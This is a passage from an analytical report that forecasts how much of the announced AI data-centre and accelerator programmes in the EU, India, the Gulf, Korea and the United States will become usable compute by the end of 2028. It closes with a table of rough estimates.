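The EU's seven planned AI gigafactories are still at the bidding stage. Haeck (2026), in *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*, reports that Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain are backing the plans for the largest sites. Each gigafactory should be about four times as powerful as one of the EU's 19 existing AI data centres, so all seven would bring the network's total computing power to about two and a half times its present level.

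Europe has good access to American chips but is weak on finance and power. A winner that orders a transformer in mid-2027 might not receive it until mid-2029. Ansar and colleagues add that parts of west London had no room for large new grid connections until 2035, and that Dublin had a near-total halt on them from 2021 to 2025. Neither city is a candidate here, but both show how long a full grid can delay a funded project.

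The forecast should rise if the winning bidders already have grid connections and large customers, and if private investors commit their €20 billion in signed contracts. If governments have to cover the shortfall, the programme will look more like Rapidus.

### India, the Gulf and Korea

India has chosen a cheaper approach. In March 2024 its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees and a first target of 10,000 accelerators. By late 2025 private companies had offered about 38,000. The companies own the machines, and the government pays up to 40% of what they charge approved users. A machine that nobody rents earns no subsidy, so the scheme tests demand better than India's fab policies did.

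Power should not be a serious obstacle. At the same power per accelerator as the last section's example campus, 38,000 accelerators need about 90 megawatts, and India already had about 950 megawatts of data centres of all kinds in early 2024. The programme is small, however. The forecast should rise if users keep renting after their subsidies end, and fall if providers never install some of the machines they have listed.

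Ansar and colleagues expect the Gulf states to get energy and permits easily, and to open some capacity before there is enough demand for it. Chips are harder to get, because the US government decides how many to license. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, whose first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. McGuire cites an American plan to sell the Emirates 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in 2025, which would use about 83 megawatts, less than 2% of the campus's planned capacity.

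War is another risk. Epoch AI warned in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. Larger export licences would raise this forecast more than any new funding announcement.

Korea's plan looks much like the way it built its memory-chip industry. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it would supply the country with more than 260,000 accelerators. Samsung, SK, Hyundai and the internet company Naver would take about four-fifths of them, and the government about 50,000. The companies are risking their own money and have factories and services that can use the machines. It is less clear that the government's 50,000 will be well used, and the main evidence will be how much of their capacity researchers and start-ups take up.

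### The American comparison

Private companies finance most of the American buildout. Epoch AI finds that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The Colossus 2 data center has known users, since it serves SpaceX's own AI business, Anthropic and Cursor. Epoch AI expects it to reach 1,531 megawatts in February 2027, and Amazon's Indiana site for Anthropic to reach 1,925 megawatts in March 2028.

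Power is the weakest step here, though some builders install their own gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid. The forecast would fall if companies adopted AI more slowly than investors expect, because that would reduce both financing and use.

### Putting numbers on the plans

The shares below are rough judgements for the end of 2028, based on the evidence above. The Chinese row covers the AI computing centres planned or under construction in mid-2026.

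| Plan | Announced | Financed | Supplied | Powered | Used | Usable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: new AI centres | Nearly 400 centres | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 15% |
| EU: gigafactories | 700,000 accelerators | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 8% |
| India: IndiaAI Mission | 38,000 accelerators | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 36% |
| UAE: Abu Dhabi campus | 5 gigawatts | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 11% |
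| Korea: Nvidia order | 260,000 accelerators | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 30% |
| United States: large cloud companies' own sites | Sites due by 2028 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 55% |

Any of these shares could easily be wrong by a third, which makes each result uncertain by about a factor of two. The Chinese, European and Emirati plans are therefore too close to rank, but the gap between them and the American sites is probably real.

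The size of an announcement is a poor predictor of usable compute. On these figures, Korea would have about 79,000 accelerators' worth of usable compute at the end of 2028 and the EU about 57,000, although the EU has announced almost three times as many accelerators. If every European site had power by then, the EU would have about 189,000, so a forecaster would learn more from a list of signed grid connections than from the announcement of another billion euros.
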